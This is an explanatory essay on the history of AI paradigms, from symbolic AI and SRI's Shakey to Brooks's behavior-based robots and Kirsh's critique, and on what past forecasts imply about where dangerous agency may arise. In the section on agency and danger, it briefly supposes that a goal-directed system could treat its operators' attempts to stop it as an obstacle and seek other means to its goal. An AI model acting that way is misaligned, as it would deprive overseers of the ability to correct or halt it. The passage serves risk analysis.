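# Past disputes over AI paradigms and forecasts of where dangerous agency will arise

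## Background: symbolic AI, robots and the question of agency

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) has passed through several paradigms, or shared views of what intelligence consists of and how to build it. For the field's first three decades, the leading paradigm was symbolic AI, in which programs store facts as symbols and reason or plan by manipulating them. From 1985, Rodney Brooks, a robot builder at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that this approach was wrong and that intelligence had to start from a body acting in the world. The leading systems in 2026 are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mostly from text, and they follow neither approach. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, a yearly review of his own forecasts, Brooks (2026) writes that he had expected something big in AI from 2023 onwards but "had no idea it would be LLMs".

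If experts have misjudged which kind of AI would succeed, forecasts of which kind will become dangerous may also be unreliable. Much current thinking about AI risk depends on the forecast that the most serious danger will come from disembodied models, once developers have scaled them far enough by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Such models act, if at all, only through text, code or software tools. On this view, robots matter mainly as equipment that a disembodied model might one day control.

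### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon gave the best-known statement of symbolic AI in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are structures of symbols. Processes in the machine create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. Some expressions designate processes, and the system interprets such an expression by carrying out the process. Any general-purpose computer comes close to fitting this definition.

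Their hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They meant that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and that someone could organize any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence. They took humans as the standard for general intelligence, which required behavior that suits the system's ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

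On this account, problem solving is search. The machine generates candidate structures and modifies them until one passes a test for being a solution. It cannot try every candidate, so it needs rules of thumb for generating promising ones early.

Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis to the germ theory of disease, a short qualitative law that researchers can use to decide what to look for, and stressed that it could be false. They pointed to working programs as evidence that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. Chess programs, for example, had progressed from merely making legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence that symbol systems are necessary came from psychology, where symbol-manipulating programs reproduced the steps that people reported while thinking aloud. They also counted the lack of any equally specific rival theory in their favor, which is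 the weakest part of their case because it would no longer hold if a rival appeared. Critics later objected that symbols need grounding in the world and that intelligent behavior needs non-symbolic processing. *The Physical Symbol System Hypothesis* (Nilsson, 2007) examines these and other objections.

### Shakey

By the time of the lecture, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had already applied this view of intelligence in a robot, Shakey, which it ran from 1966 to 1972. *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), a retrospective whose authors include two of the robot's builders, describes an electronics rack on wheels with sensors on top and no arm. The robot carried a television camera, a range-finder and touch sensors, and a radio link connected it to a large computer elsewhere in the building.

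*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) named the method sense-model-plan-act. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of reports, shows how it worked in practice. Vision programs picked out walls, doors and blocks in the camera image, and the computer entered what they found into a world model, a list of statements in formal logic such as "this box is in that room" or "this doorway is clear". One series of experiments began with 170 such statements. A planning program called STRIPS then looked for a sequence of actions that would make the goal true. For each action, it had lists of the conditions that must hold beforehand, the statements the action would make true and the statements it might make false. A final program sent the actions to the robot and checked after each one which steps of the plan still applied.

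In one experiment, which the team first described on paper and later carried out and filmed, Shakey received a typed command to block a certain door of the clock room with box 2. STRIPS produced a five-step plan: go to the door of a neighboring room, go through it, go to the door of the clock room, go through it, and push the box into place. The model marked the contents of the neighboring room as unknown, and the experimenters placed an extra box there, in the robot's path. The vision program detected and measured the box, named it BOX3 and added it to the model. The control program then found another version of the same general plan, which took Shakey through a different room and into the clock room by the door it was about to block.

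On a very good day, Shakey could form and carry out such a plan "over a period of hours", according to Moravec (1998) in *Shakey the robot*. Edward Feigenbaum, in the retrospective by Kuipers and colleagues, doubts that Shakey covered one kilometer in its whole working life. According to Brooks, Shakey and similar robots spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning and acting.

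The rooms had to be simple for a related reason. A planner that works on a model can ignore the world only while the model is correct, and the vision programs of the time could produce a correct model only of a very plain world. So the SRI team painted the blocks red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, put dark molding along the base of the light walls and used overhead lighting that removed nearly all shadows. The model also had to stay correct as the robot moved, since each move might make statements such as "the robot is next to the box" false. The programmers had the action routines update a few basic facts, such as the robot's position, and tagged every other statement with the basic facts it depended on, so that the system could discard the statement once one of those facts no longer held.

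Brooks was a rival, and his account of Shakey serves his own case. But the SRI reports support him on the artificial setting. They call the environment "real, but contrived" and describe their first step towards general vision as "very small indeed". Brooks also complains that such robots could not cope with change. He reports that a person playing "gremlin" would secretly move a block perhaps once in a run of many hours, that Shakey would not perceive the move as it happened, and that none of these early systems later worked in a truly changing environment. This criticism holds for speed and generality, but much less for flexibility within the painted rooms, since Shakey did recover from the surprise box. He concedes, too, that twenty years later no mobile robot in a more ordinary setting, such as an office, had matched everything Shakey did.

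### Situated and embodied

In the same 1991 paper, Brooks defines two terms that help separate questions often confused in arguments about robots. He calls a robot situated if it deals with the here and now of the world, which directly influences its behavior, rather than with abstract descriptions. He calls it embodied if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions immediately change what it senses. A machine can have either property without the other. Brooks's 2026 scorecard repeats the definitions and gives an example of each combination.

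| Situated | Embodied | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers |
| No | Yes | A robot that someone throws into the air and that moves its limbs to stop its own rotation, with only a motion sensor to go by, before landing in a net |
| Yes | Hardly | A robot with a face and voice that suits its words, tone and expression to the person in front of it |
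| Yes | Yes | A warehouse robot that avoids people and vehicles and yields to a light push on its handle, however heavy its load |

The talking face has hardware, and a person can see it, but it exchanges no forces with its surroundings, so Brooks counts it as embodied only "in its presence". A system can also be situated without a physical body. In 1991 Brooks described the Turing test, in which a machine converses by teletype and tries to pass for a person, as totally disembodied but somewhat situated, because the machine has to answer in good time. By the same reasoning, a program that works on a live computer system and responds to what it finds there can be considerably situated. This is directly relevant to language-model agents, which run a language model in a loop where it chooses actions and receives the results.

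### Agency and danger

People have feared machines with purposes of their own since at least the time of the robot Shakey. In November 1970 *Life* magazine introduced Shakey to its readers as "a machine with a mind of its own", and Kuipers and colleagues recall the magazine's reporter, Brad Darrach, as one of those who worried that machines might take over the world. Shakey, which needed hours to push a block, gave little reason for that worry. To judge which machines would justify it, we need a definition of agency.

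The useful definitions of agency are based on behavior. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the word for persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it runs, with limited resources and in an environment that is not fully specified. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) places the lower boundary where a system selects, orders and revises its actions in relation to an aim. A thermostat that reacts or a script that executes is therefore not an agent in the stronger sense. On these definitions, an observer should look for persistence towards a goal, flexibility when circumstances change, and a choice among means. Shakey had a little of each. It kept to the goal of blocking the door through a series of actions, and when one route failed it took another.

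None of that is dangerous in itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but all the program can do is move pieces. The paper calls the actions open to a system its affordances, and notes that more affordances mean more choices and more complex ones. Dangerous agency is the persistent, flexible pursuit of goals that a system's operators did not intend, with the means to do serious harm. Flexibility distinguishes it from other technical hazards. When engineers block one way for a chemical plant to fail, the plant does not search for another, but a system that chooses its own means may, and it can treat its operators' attempts to stop it as one more obstacle. The means of harm can be physical, such as motors, or digital, such as passwords.

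It also leaves consciousness aside. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends describing AI systems as if they had beliefs and goals where this helps characterize their behavior, without claiming that they have mental states. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) likewise separates the functional side of agency from the question of experience. It discusses a survey in which most theories of consciousness refer to agency in some way, which suggests that agency is necessary for consciousness. This does not imply that consciousness is necessary for agency, and a system that felt nothing could still pursue a harmful goal with great persistence.

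A simple malfunction can threaten safety, and even cause grave injury, without the machine working towards an end its makers did not intend. Brooks describes two cases. A driverless taxi from the American company Cruise dragged a person for tens of feet just after another car had hit them. During the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025, Waymo taxis stood at dark traffic lights and blocked intersections because they were sending requests for human confirmation faster than the company's staff could answer them.

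### What a forecast about a paradigm can assert

Predictions about kinds of AI are hard to score, partly because one sentence may contain several claims that different evidence would refute. Some of these claims are about difficulty. In 1966 the SRI team decided against extensive research on vision because it considered existing methods "more than adequate" for its purpose. According to Kuipers and colleagues, the team then found very little usable technology and had to start its own vision effort. Such an error wastes time and money but does not refute the underlying theory of intelligence.

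A necessity claim, that intelligence or agency cannot arise without some ingredient, is bolder because one clear counterexample refutes it. Brooks reports that the mathematician Alan Turing argued in 1948 that a machine would need a body for some fields, such as learning languages. Language models have since become fluent without one. It is less clear whether neural networks refute Newell and Simon's necessity claim. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language models represent information as vectors and that nothing in their design explicitly encourages symbol manipulation, yet even GPT-3, an early model, solved school mathematics problems in steps that resemble symbolic reasoning. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, argue that neural networks now match people fairly well on abilities that once seemed to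 require symbols, such as combining familiar parts in new ways. But they add that the networks learn from data that symbolic systems generated, and they leave open how far the networks implement such a system internally. A defender of the hypothesis can still argue that they do, because Newell and Simon never said how deep an analysis might have to go to find one.

Sufficiency claims, which hold that some method will produce intelligence or agency if people extend it far enough, fail more slowly. No number of disappointing robots could strictly refute Newell and Simon, because they could always reply that nobody had yet built a large enough, properly organized symbol system. Repeated failure makes that reply less believable, while a single success would establish the claim.

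Forecasts of timing are the easiest to check. Brooks published dated predictions in 2018 and has promised to score them every January until 2050. He predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023. He was right about the date, though he says this was luck, and he had not specified what the next big thing would be. A good record on dates is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster can predict which kind of system is coming.

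The assumption about disembodied models combines several of these claims: that dangerous agency doesn't require a body, that scaling is sufficient or nearly so, and that models will become dangerous before robots do. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, Turing's mistake about language counts against the claim that a body is necessary, but it doesn't support the claim that scaling is enough.

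## Brooks's robots and the case for building intelligence from the body up

Brooks later opposed world models, but he initially planned to use them. The mobile robot project at MIT began in January 1985 (Flynn and Brooks, 1987, *MIT Mobile Robots*), and a month later Brooks set out his plans for it in *A Mobile Robot Project* (1985). He wanted a robot that would work in the same rooms as its builders, and refused to build a special environment like the one SRI had built for Shakey. But he also planned to give the robot maps of how places lie relative to one another, and explicit models of every uncertainty in its sensing and movement.

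By September he had a different design, the subsumption architecture, in which each added layer of control can override the signals of the layers below it. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1985) tested it only on a simulated robot. The version published under the same title the following March (Brooks 1986) added a physical robot. Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that the design "touched off a firestorm of interest in autonomous robots".

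### How the layers work

SRI had divided Shakey's control system by function, into sensing, modeling, planning and acting. Such a robot can do nothing until every part exists, and changing one part may force changes in its neighbors. Brooks divided the control system by what the robot should be able to do, and listed eight levels of competence, numbered from 0. At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders about, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. Level 3 adds maps and routes, and level 4 adds the detection of changes in the surroundings. At levels 5 to 7 the robot reasons about identifiable objects, plans changes to the world and revises its plans based on how objects behave. SRI had started with planning and reasoning, but Brooks put them at the highest levels, which he still expected to reach in 1986.

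The builder first completes a layer of control for level 0, tests it thoroughly and never changes it again. The second layer can read data from the first and replace some of the first layer's signals with its own, and the two together achieve level 1. The builder adds further layers in the same way. The robot works as soon as the first layer is ready. If a higher layer fails to produce a result in time, the lower layers continue to control the robot, though less competently.

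Each layer consists of small modules that send one another messages along fixed connections, or "wires". A module is a finite state machine, which means it is always in one of a few states and switches between them when a message arrives or a timer runs out. Sixteen states were more than enough for any module Brooks had written. The modules share no memory and do not acknowledge messages. Each input holds only the latest message, so a new one can overwrite an old one the module has not yet read. Brooks writes that messages get lost quite often.

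Brooks's first robot, Allen, was about 17 inches across and 30 inches tall. It carried two cameras and a ring of twelve sonars, which measure distance by timing the echo of a sound pulse. Most of its computing ran on a separate machine, connected by radio.

The lowest layer made Allen avoid things. One module turned the sonar readings into a map of the obstacles around the robot. Another, Feelforce, treated each detected point as a force pushing the robot away and added up the forces. When the total was large enough, a third module, Runaway, sent a command to Turn, the steering module. Another module, Collide, stopped the robot if something was directly ahead. With this layer alone, Allen found an open space, stayed there until somebody approached, and then moved away. Two people working together could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

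The second layer made Allen wander. The Wander module chose a new heading about every ten seconds, and the Avoid module added this heading to the pushes from the obstacles. The third layer made Allen explore. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, the Whenlook module started a search for a corridor of free space. The Pathplan module then steered towards the far end of the corridor and tracked how far the robot had actually moved. Brooks had designed this layer for stereo vision, but the vision program was not ready, so he used a sonar-based corridor finder instead.

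A higher layer can interfere with a lower one by inhibition or suppression. An inhibiting signal blocks all messages from a module's output for a set time, and those messages are lost. A suppressing signal blocks the usual messages to a module's input for a set time and is delivered in their place, and the module handles it like any other input. Whenlook inhibited wandering so that Allen would stay put while it searched for a corridor. Avoid suppressed Runaway's commands to Turn, replacing "move away from the obstacles" with "go this way, but keep clear of the obstacles". *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) reports that in most of the later robots, either kind of signal took effect for only about 0.08 seconds, so a higher layer had to keep sending to stay in control.

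As an invented example of the calculation in Avoid, suppose that an obstacle *d* meters away repels the robot with a force of 1/*d*², and that Wander has just output a heading of due north with a strength of 2. A box due east of the robot pushes it due west. Avoid adds the two vectors, which turns the heading west of north by the angle whose tangent is the force divided by 2.

| Distance to the box | Push to the west | Resulting heading |
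|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.06 | 2° west of north |
| 2 m | 0.25 | 7° west of north |
| 1 m | 1 | 27° west of north |
| 0.5 m | 4 | 63° west of north |

Because the push falls with the square of the distance, the box makes almost no difference until the robot is close to it. At 1 m, a robot with only the lowest layer would either stay where it was or move due west, away from the box. With the second layer, it still moves away from the box but also moves north.

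The same arithmetic can bring the robot to a standstill. Suppose the third layer directs it to a point due north, again with a strength of 2, and a wall blocks the route. Avoid ignores totals too weak to be worth a movement, which in this example means any total of 1 or less. At 2 m from the wall the total is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, and the robot advances. At 1 m it is 2 − 1 = 1, and the robot stops. Allen got stuck in this way when faulty sonar readings led it to choose a goal beyond a wall. It sat still until Whenlook, which monitors only whether the robot is idle, started a search for another corridor, so the robot recovered without any part of it identifying the problem.

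Allen ran for several hours in a cluttered laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though Brooks adds that the moving obstacles had been "careful to move slowly". In 1991 Brooks wrote that Allen had done better on comparable tasks than the Cart, an earlier Stanford robot that built world models, and had used much less computation. He didn't compare Allen's performance with Shakey's, because their tasks were too different. Shakey could not have dodged people in a machine room, and nobody could have asked Allen to block a particular door with a particular box, because it had no way of representing either.

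### Herbert, Genghis and Toto

Allen was followed by a family of robots. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with three layers of control each, showed how little computing the method needed, since the program fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. Herbert, a far more ambitious robot, was meant to wander through offices, find an empty soda can on a desk, pick it up and bring it back to where the robot had started. It had an arm, a laser range-finder and 30 infrared sensors. *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (Connell, 1989) describes how more than 40 independent behaviors, running on 24 small processors, controlled it.

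These behaviors sent each other no messages. Each one read sensors and issued commands, and when commands conflicted, a fixed priority order determined which reached the motors. No behavior stored anything for longer than three seconds. They worked together because each responded to changes the others had made in the world. For instance, the can-finder turned the robot until its arm lined up with a can. The arm's behaviors monitored the wheels, and when the wheels stopped, the arm began to search. When something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed, and once it had closed, the arm drew back. So if a person put a can between the fingers, Herbert took it and carried on as if it had found the can itself.

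Herbert found its way home without a map. It followed rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left", with one set for when its hand was empty and another for when it was holding something. If the designer chose the rules well, the second set took the robot back along its own path. But the designer had to know how the offices were laid out, so Herbert could do without a map partly because Connell had built his own knowledge of the route into the rules.

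Brooks reports that Herbert reliably found cans in some tens of trials, picked them up in more than a hundred, and navigated for many hours. It completed the entire task only once, in "one finale". He blames the hardware for the lack of further full runs, because the average time before a chip worked loose from its socket was no more than 15 minutes. He may well be right, but that still leaves good evidence for each skill and only one success at combining them, which was what he most needed to demonstrate to support his theory.

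Genghis, a six-legged robot weighing one kilogram, is a better test of adding layers. The first layers made it stand up and then walk without sensors. Later layers used force sensors to adapt its steps to rough ground and lift its legs over obstacles, whiskers to raise its feet in time, and heat sensors to detect and follow a person. According to Brooks, each new ability was added without altering the existing network. Genghis had no central record of where its body was, or even of where any one leg was, because separate parts of the network controlled the motors of a single leg. Pattie Maes and Brooks also programmed an early six-legged robot to learn when to use each leg behavior, with a switch on its belly that signaled failure. After about twenty trials per leg, which took a minute or two, the robot had gone from flailing to a regular gait with three feet on the ground at a time.

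Maja Mataric programmed the robot Toto to build and use a map, which countered the objection that such robots never could. Toto followed walls using twelve sonars and a compass, and one set of behaviors detected landmarks such as walls, corridors and clutter. When Toto reached a new landmark, a spare group of modules was assigned to that place and linked to the groups for neighboring places, and the resulting network was the map. A person sent Toto somewhere by pressing a button that activated the destination's group. The activation spread from neighbor to neighbor, adding up the distance on the way, and when it reached the group for Toto's current position, it gave the direction to take next. Toto repeated this at each landmark and so followed the shortest path, though no part of it held a complete route.

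Later versions of Toto could also predict the next landmark, which let them detect when they were lost and find their place again. They therefore had internal states that stood for places and guided their choice of route. Most people would call these representations, and Brooks agreed. He complained that critics had misread him as rejecting all representation, when he had rejected only the traditional kind, in which a program retrieves, combines and rearranges symbols from a central store. This position is more modest than the title of his best-known paper, *Intelligence Without Representation*, suggests, and it is easier to defend.

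### Behavior that looks goal-directed

Brooks concluded from these robots that behavior that seems goal-directed can emerge from parts that have no goals. His clearest case is Squirt, a robot of about 50 grams. It hid in a dark corner, waited for a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, and then moved to a new hiding place near the source of the noise. One layer of its control program drove it in a spiral until its light sensor registered darkness, and another occasionally overrode the first and sent it straight towards the last sound. The entire program took up 1,300 bytes, yet an observer might say that Squirt wanted to be close to activity without being seen.

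Another program combined two unreliable vision routines. One tracked a blob in the camera image but often lost it, and the other detected movement but produced many false signals. A robot that switched between them could reliably follow a black trash can on a string, a grey notebook on a grey carpet or a pink plastic flamingo. The program contained no description of an object or of a target to pursue.

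This matters for forecasts of agency because, if Brooks is right, an engineer may find no stored goal in a machine that behaves as if it had one. That favors the behavioral definitions of agency, which depend on persistence, flexibility and a choice among means. By those standards, Herbert was persistent, and flexible enough to accept a can from a stranger, but it had almost no choice of means. If someone had locked the office door, Herbert could not have looked for a key, waited for the cleaner, or gone to the kitchen because cans are usually there. The goals belonged to its designer rather than to any of its parts, and the designer had worked out in advance nearly every way the robot could serve them. Brooks warned that observers easily credit such robots with more internal structure than they have.

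### The arguments for starting with a body

Brooks also argued that abstraction hides the hard part of the problem. Researchers who studied reasoning usually began by writing down the facts of a situation as symbols, assuming that a perception system would one day supply them. In a standard exercise, a program had to work out how a monkey could use a box to reach some bananas. It was given a description containing a box, bananas and the relation of being above. Brooks points out that somebody had already decided which features mattered. These features would have been useless for a different task, such as finding out whether the bananas were rotten. Picking out what matters in a cluttered scene is a large part of being intelligent, and the programmer had done it before the program started. Shakey illustrates the difficulty, since SRI first expected existing vision methods to be adequate and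 later had to paint the blocks.

The argument also applies to how researchers divide up the work. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes Brooks's view that human-level intelligence is "too complex and little understood" for anyone to break it into the right parts. If researchers have chosen the wrong parts, better planners and better vision programs will not add up to an intelligent system. The abstract of Brooks's original paper, *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), proposes dividing the system into activities instead, each running from perception to action. Researchers can then see at once whether the parts of a complete robot work together. Brooks wrote elsewhere that year that with a physical robot there is "no room for cheating", although he conceded in a footnote that a researcher could still cheat by simplifying the room the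 robot operated in.

From this Brooks arrived at the physical grounding hypothesis, which he offered as a rival to Newell and Simon's. It holds that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, getting all its knowledge from physical sensors and expressing all its goals as physical action. Anything a person types in or reads off a screen does not count as grounded.

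The argument about abstraction gives a good reason to distrust research that assumes perception away, but it does not show that every intelligent system needs motors. It is about how researchers deceive themselves, and they could avoid that mistake without accepting the broader conclusion. To close the gap, Brooks added an argument about meaning. A system that knows the world only through an encyclopedia can explain each symbol only through other symbols, and the explanations never reach anything outside the text. Contact with the world would end the regress. Brooks presented this argument more cautiously than his engineering claims, attributing it partly to other people and saying only that the opposite view, on which a mind might work in isolation from the world, "may not be correct".

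Brooks's second argument comes from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates 550 million years ago, insects 450 million, mammals 250 million, and the immediate ancestors of the great apes 18 million. Humans appeared in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, agriculture 19,000, writing less than 5,000 and expert knowledge a few hundred. Because evolution took far longer to produce animals that could move, sense their surroundings and survive than it took to get from those animals to expert knowledge, Brooks argued that moving and sensing must be the hard part. He concluded that problem solving, language and reason are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are ...".

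Brooks considered another reading of the same evolutionary dates, in which symbols were the decisive invention and AI researchers could therefore skip the early stages and start with symbols. He replied that robots based on symbols had done worse than robots grounded in sensing and action. He took this to show that symbols without grounding do not fit a robot's sensors and motors. This is a fair point about robots, but it depends on the system having sensors and motors.

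The dates also pose a problem for the argument. Nearly 3 billion of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first vertebrates appeared, and for most of that time life consisted of cells and simple organisms with nothing like acute vision or skilled movement. If elapsed time measures difficulty, then the hardest problem was building a good cell, and nobody thinks AI researchers have to solve that first. Elapsed time may also reflect luck, or a lack of selection for the next step. Still, the argument was a useful correction to a common mistake. People tend to think chess is hard and walking is easy because they notice the effort of chess but not of walking, and work on robots in the 1970s and 1980s had shown that for machines it was closer to the reverse.

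The third argument is that the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps an internal description has to keep it correct, whereas the world is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot can rely on the world instead if it senses the right things often enough. *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* (Brooks, 1990) explains why sensor errors make this approach attractive. Suppose a robot builds part of a model from noisy readings and then moves. It must match new noisy readings against the uncertain model without knowing exactly how far it has moved, and the errors build up. A robot that responds directly to its sensors has to do much less of this matching.

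Brooks gave the example of Connell's robot, whose compass pointed in different directions in different parts of the building, but always in the same direction at any one spot. That would be a serious fault in a robot with a geometric map, but it hardly matters in one that only has to behave consistently each time it comes to the same place. Brooks still expected some uncertainty, and he wanted the designer to deal with it beforehand. The designer could, for example, define wall-following as keeping three sonar readings within certain ranges, and then prove that the robot's responses would keep them there in any surroundings that could have produced those readings.

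Brooks cited Shakey as evidence for this view too. Shakey's planner treated actions such as pushing a box as certain to succeed. They usually did succeed, because the routines that carried them out were tight loops of sensing and acting that did not use the world model. On this account, the reliable part of the most famous planning robot was already built in Brooks's way. His argument is strongest for walking, grasping and steering, where the robot can sense the relevant facts directly, and weaker for tasks that depend on what is in another room, what someone else is thinking or what will happen next week.

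### Commitments that later evidence can test

In these arguments, Brooks made several claims that could be checked decades later. Early in the project, he aimed for insect-level intelligence within two years. He also endorsed an argument by Hans Moravec, the builder of the Cart, that mobility, acute vision and survival skills are a necessary basis for true intelligence, and he declared that typed input and output were "no longer of interest".

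| Commitment | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insect-level intelligence within two years | Timing, as a goal | Robots that still fall well short of insects after that time |
| Mobility and acute vision are prerequisites of higher intelligence | Necessity | A system that reasons well but has never moved or seen |
| Language and reason are rather simple once sensing and moving are in place | Difficulty | Robots that move and sense well but do not go on to acquire language or reason |
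| Typed input and output are no longer of interest | Necessity | Major progress from systems that only read and write text |
| Neural networks are a separate subject | Relevance | Neural networks that achieve what behavior-based robots were supposed to achieve |
| Behavior-based robotics can cover "the whole story" | Sufficiency | Robots that keep needing a planner or a central model for harder tasks |

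Some of these claims are firmer than others. Brooks dismissed neural networks in a footnote, calling his work "completely unrelated" to them. He did not predict that they would fail, so at most he overlooked them. The claim about language and reason is conditional, and only a robot that could already sense and move well would properly test it. The last claim is the boldest. Several groups had begun to put a symbolic planner on top of a layer of quick reactions, and some people suspected that Brooks privately agreed with them and was exaggerating for effect. Brooks denied it. He thought that such hybrids extended the planner's limits only slightly, and that his own approach would eventually explain human intelligence as well. He expected thought and consciousness to emerge without being programmed as robots and their surroundings became more complex.

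Brooks admitted in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that nothing anyone had built came close to what many people dreamed of. The problems he listed as unsolved in 1990 included how to make more than about a dozen behaviors work together, how to combine information from several senses when a task required it, and how to generate new behaviors automatically instead of writing each one by hand. Asked whether the approach could scale to arbitrarily complex systems, he replied that nobody could say yes, and that the same was true of symbolic AI. By 1991 his newest six-legged robot had more than 150 sensors, but he still described it as nowhere near as complex as an insect. He did not withdraw any of the commitments in the table, but these admissions show that he regarded them as bets that evidence would settle.

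### Kirsh on what concepts add

David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote the most thorough early reply, *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (Kirsh, 1991). He wrote it in the winter of 1987–88 in response to a manuscript of *Intelligence Without Representation*, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the two papers in the same volume. Kirsh deliberately put Brooks's position in a sharp form, as the claim that 97% of human activity needs no concepts and depends on control mechanisms that we share with insects.

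Kirsh accepted much of this. He thought that "nothing but good" could come from finding out how much behavior a machine could produce without concepts, and he used the example of a jigsaw puzzle to explain why the answer might be "a lot". A player need not think ahead, because a piece that fits will never turn out to be a mistake. Nor does the player need a full description of every piece, because a corner or a notch usually settles whether it fits, and trying a piece in the gap shows which detail to look at. The puzzle demands more perception than reasoning. Kirsh called such activity situation-determined, and argued that in these cases a creature can trade representation for control. It needs to know where and when to look, and which of its skills to use.

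By a concept he meant something more than an internal signal. Allen's wires carried signals that varied with the distance of a wall, and if that is enough for representation, then Brooks's robots were full of it. To have the concept *red*, a creature must be able to pick out what red things have in common and consider that something else might be red too. It can combine the concept with others and think about cases that are not in front of it. Kirsh listed five kinds of activity in which the cues present at the moment cannot determine what to do:

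- dealing with other agents, whose behavior one has to predict;
- preparing for things that are out of sight or in the future;
- using knowledge that does not depend on one's own viewpoint, such as a recipe or a piece of advice;
- solving problems, such as how to rearrange a refrigerator so that a new pot will fit;
- creative activity, including much of our use of language.

Making tea involves several of these at once. A mechanism like Herbert's might pour the water and stir, but the task also requires knowing how many guests there are, whether there are enough cups, and how to load the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlor.

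Concepts, on his account, help with action because they organize memory and allow a creature to consider the future. When the present reliably indicates what will happen next, a network of simple modules can be wired to respond to it, but when the same scene might lead to several outcomes that call for different responses, the creature has to weigh them. Concepts also make it possible to use information from other people, which a robot that responds only to what it senses has no way to store. If someone tells you that a friend has broken both legs in a car accident, you expect to see a person on crutches, and you recognize the friend from a distance despite the unfamiliar outline.

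Kirsh's example from perception was a robot that explores by trial and error and must sometimes return to an earlier point. On the way back it sees everything from the other side, so it needs a record of the place that does not depend on the angle of view. Grasping raises a similar difficulty. The right grip depends on an object's shape, weight, hardness and texture. A table with an entry for every combination would be enormous, so it is simpler to work out a few general properties of the object and calculate the grip from those. Kirsh noted that these properties are representations but not yet concepts, since a creature can use them to grasp without being able to think about them.

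He argues that a robot needs abstract descriptions to apply what it learns about one object to another. Suppose a robot recognizes a Coke can by a streak of red and a shiny round surface. This skill will not transfer to a coffee cup, which has neither. The two objects share almost no small visual details, but both are small containers that a hand can hold. Unless the robot can describe them at that more abstract level, an engineer must add another layer for cups, and another for each new kind of object after that.

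To examine control, he asked what a household robot would need to make a midnight snack. Brooks's robots chose between behaviors by a fixed order of priority, or by something like a set of filling tanks in which the fullest determines the behavior. This might be enough for hunger and thirst, but it cannot account for a person who skips a poor breakfast because of a voucher for a five-course lunch, and who also cares about taste, diet and comfort. Such wants have to be compared, which requires a way to represent the desired states of affairs. Recovering from failure also takes more than priorities. A repairer who has tried the usual fixes on a broken radio starts reasoning about how the radio works, whereas a robot that can only fall back on a simpler behavior soon has nothing left to try.

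Brooks's main empirical objection was that the real world does not leave a creature enough time to search its memory and reason about what it finds. Kirsh replied that a person composing a sentence chooses among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds, and that nobody doubts concepts are involved. He admitted that how people do this was "a total mystery". But the example still shows that conceptual processing can be fast, and if it can be fast in speech, there is no obvious reason why it should be slow everywhere else.

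He also had a rival explanation for the evolutionary dates. Once people had language, they could pass on what they had learned, and culture transmits information far faster than genes do. The higher skills may have developed quickly because language sped up everything that came after it. If so, the short time they took is weak evidence that they are simple, and language was more than a small final addition.

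### "But it can't do X"

In 1990 Brooks replied to objections like these, though he did not mention Kirsh. He reported in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that after his talks people would name some ability his robots lacked and imply that this, at least, required a return to symbols. He called the inference a fallacy. Nobody complains that a medical diagnosis program cannot climb mountains, he argued, and it would be unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it does not play chess. He acknowledged that a diagnosis program is meant only to diagnose, whereas he claimed to have found the foundation of all intelligence. But the symbolic school made an equally large claim and was allowed to work towards it step by step, so he thought his own school should have the same freedom.

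This is a reasonable defense of a young research program. Five years of work had produced robots that could move around ordinary offices, and it would have been foolish to abandon the method because none of them could make tea. Pointing out that a robot lacks an ability doesn't show whether later robots built the same way will lack it too.

It does not answer Kirsh, however, because he had also given a reason why the missing abilities would stay missing. In the activities on his list, the information that determines the right action is not present in the scene, so a robot cannot obtain it by sensing better or more often. Brooks needed a way for a robot to act on information about things it could not currently sense. Toto was a real step in that direction, and Kirsh wrote before Mataric had published her results. The robot remembered places, expected landmarks and could get back to where it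 had been, which meets the worry about the return journey, at least in a building with walls to follow. But by Brooks's own description, no part of the robot could use a piece of the map for another purpose. Toto could not use a tip that the east corridor was closed, or apply what it had learned about one corridor to corridors in general. Brooks considered it a merit that the map could not be manipulated, but Kirsh had said that manipulation was what concepts were for.

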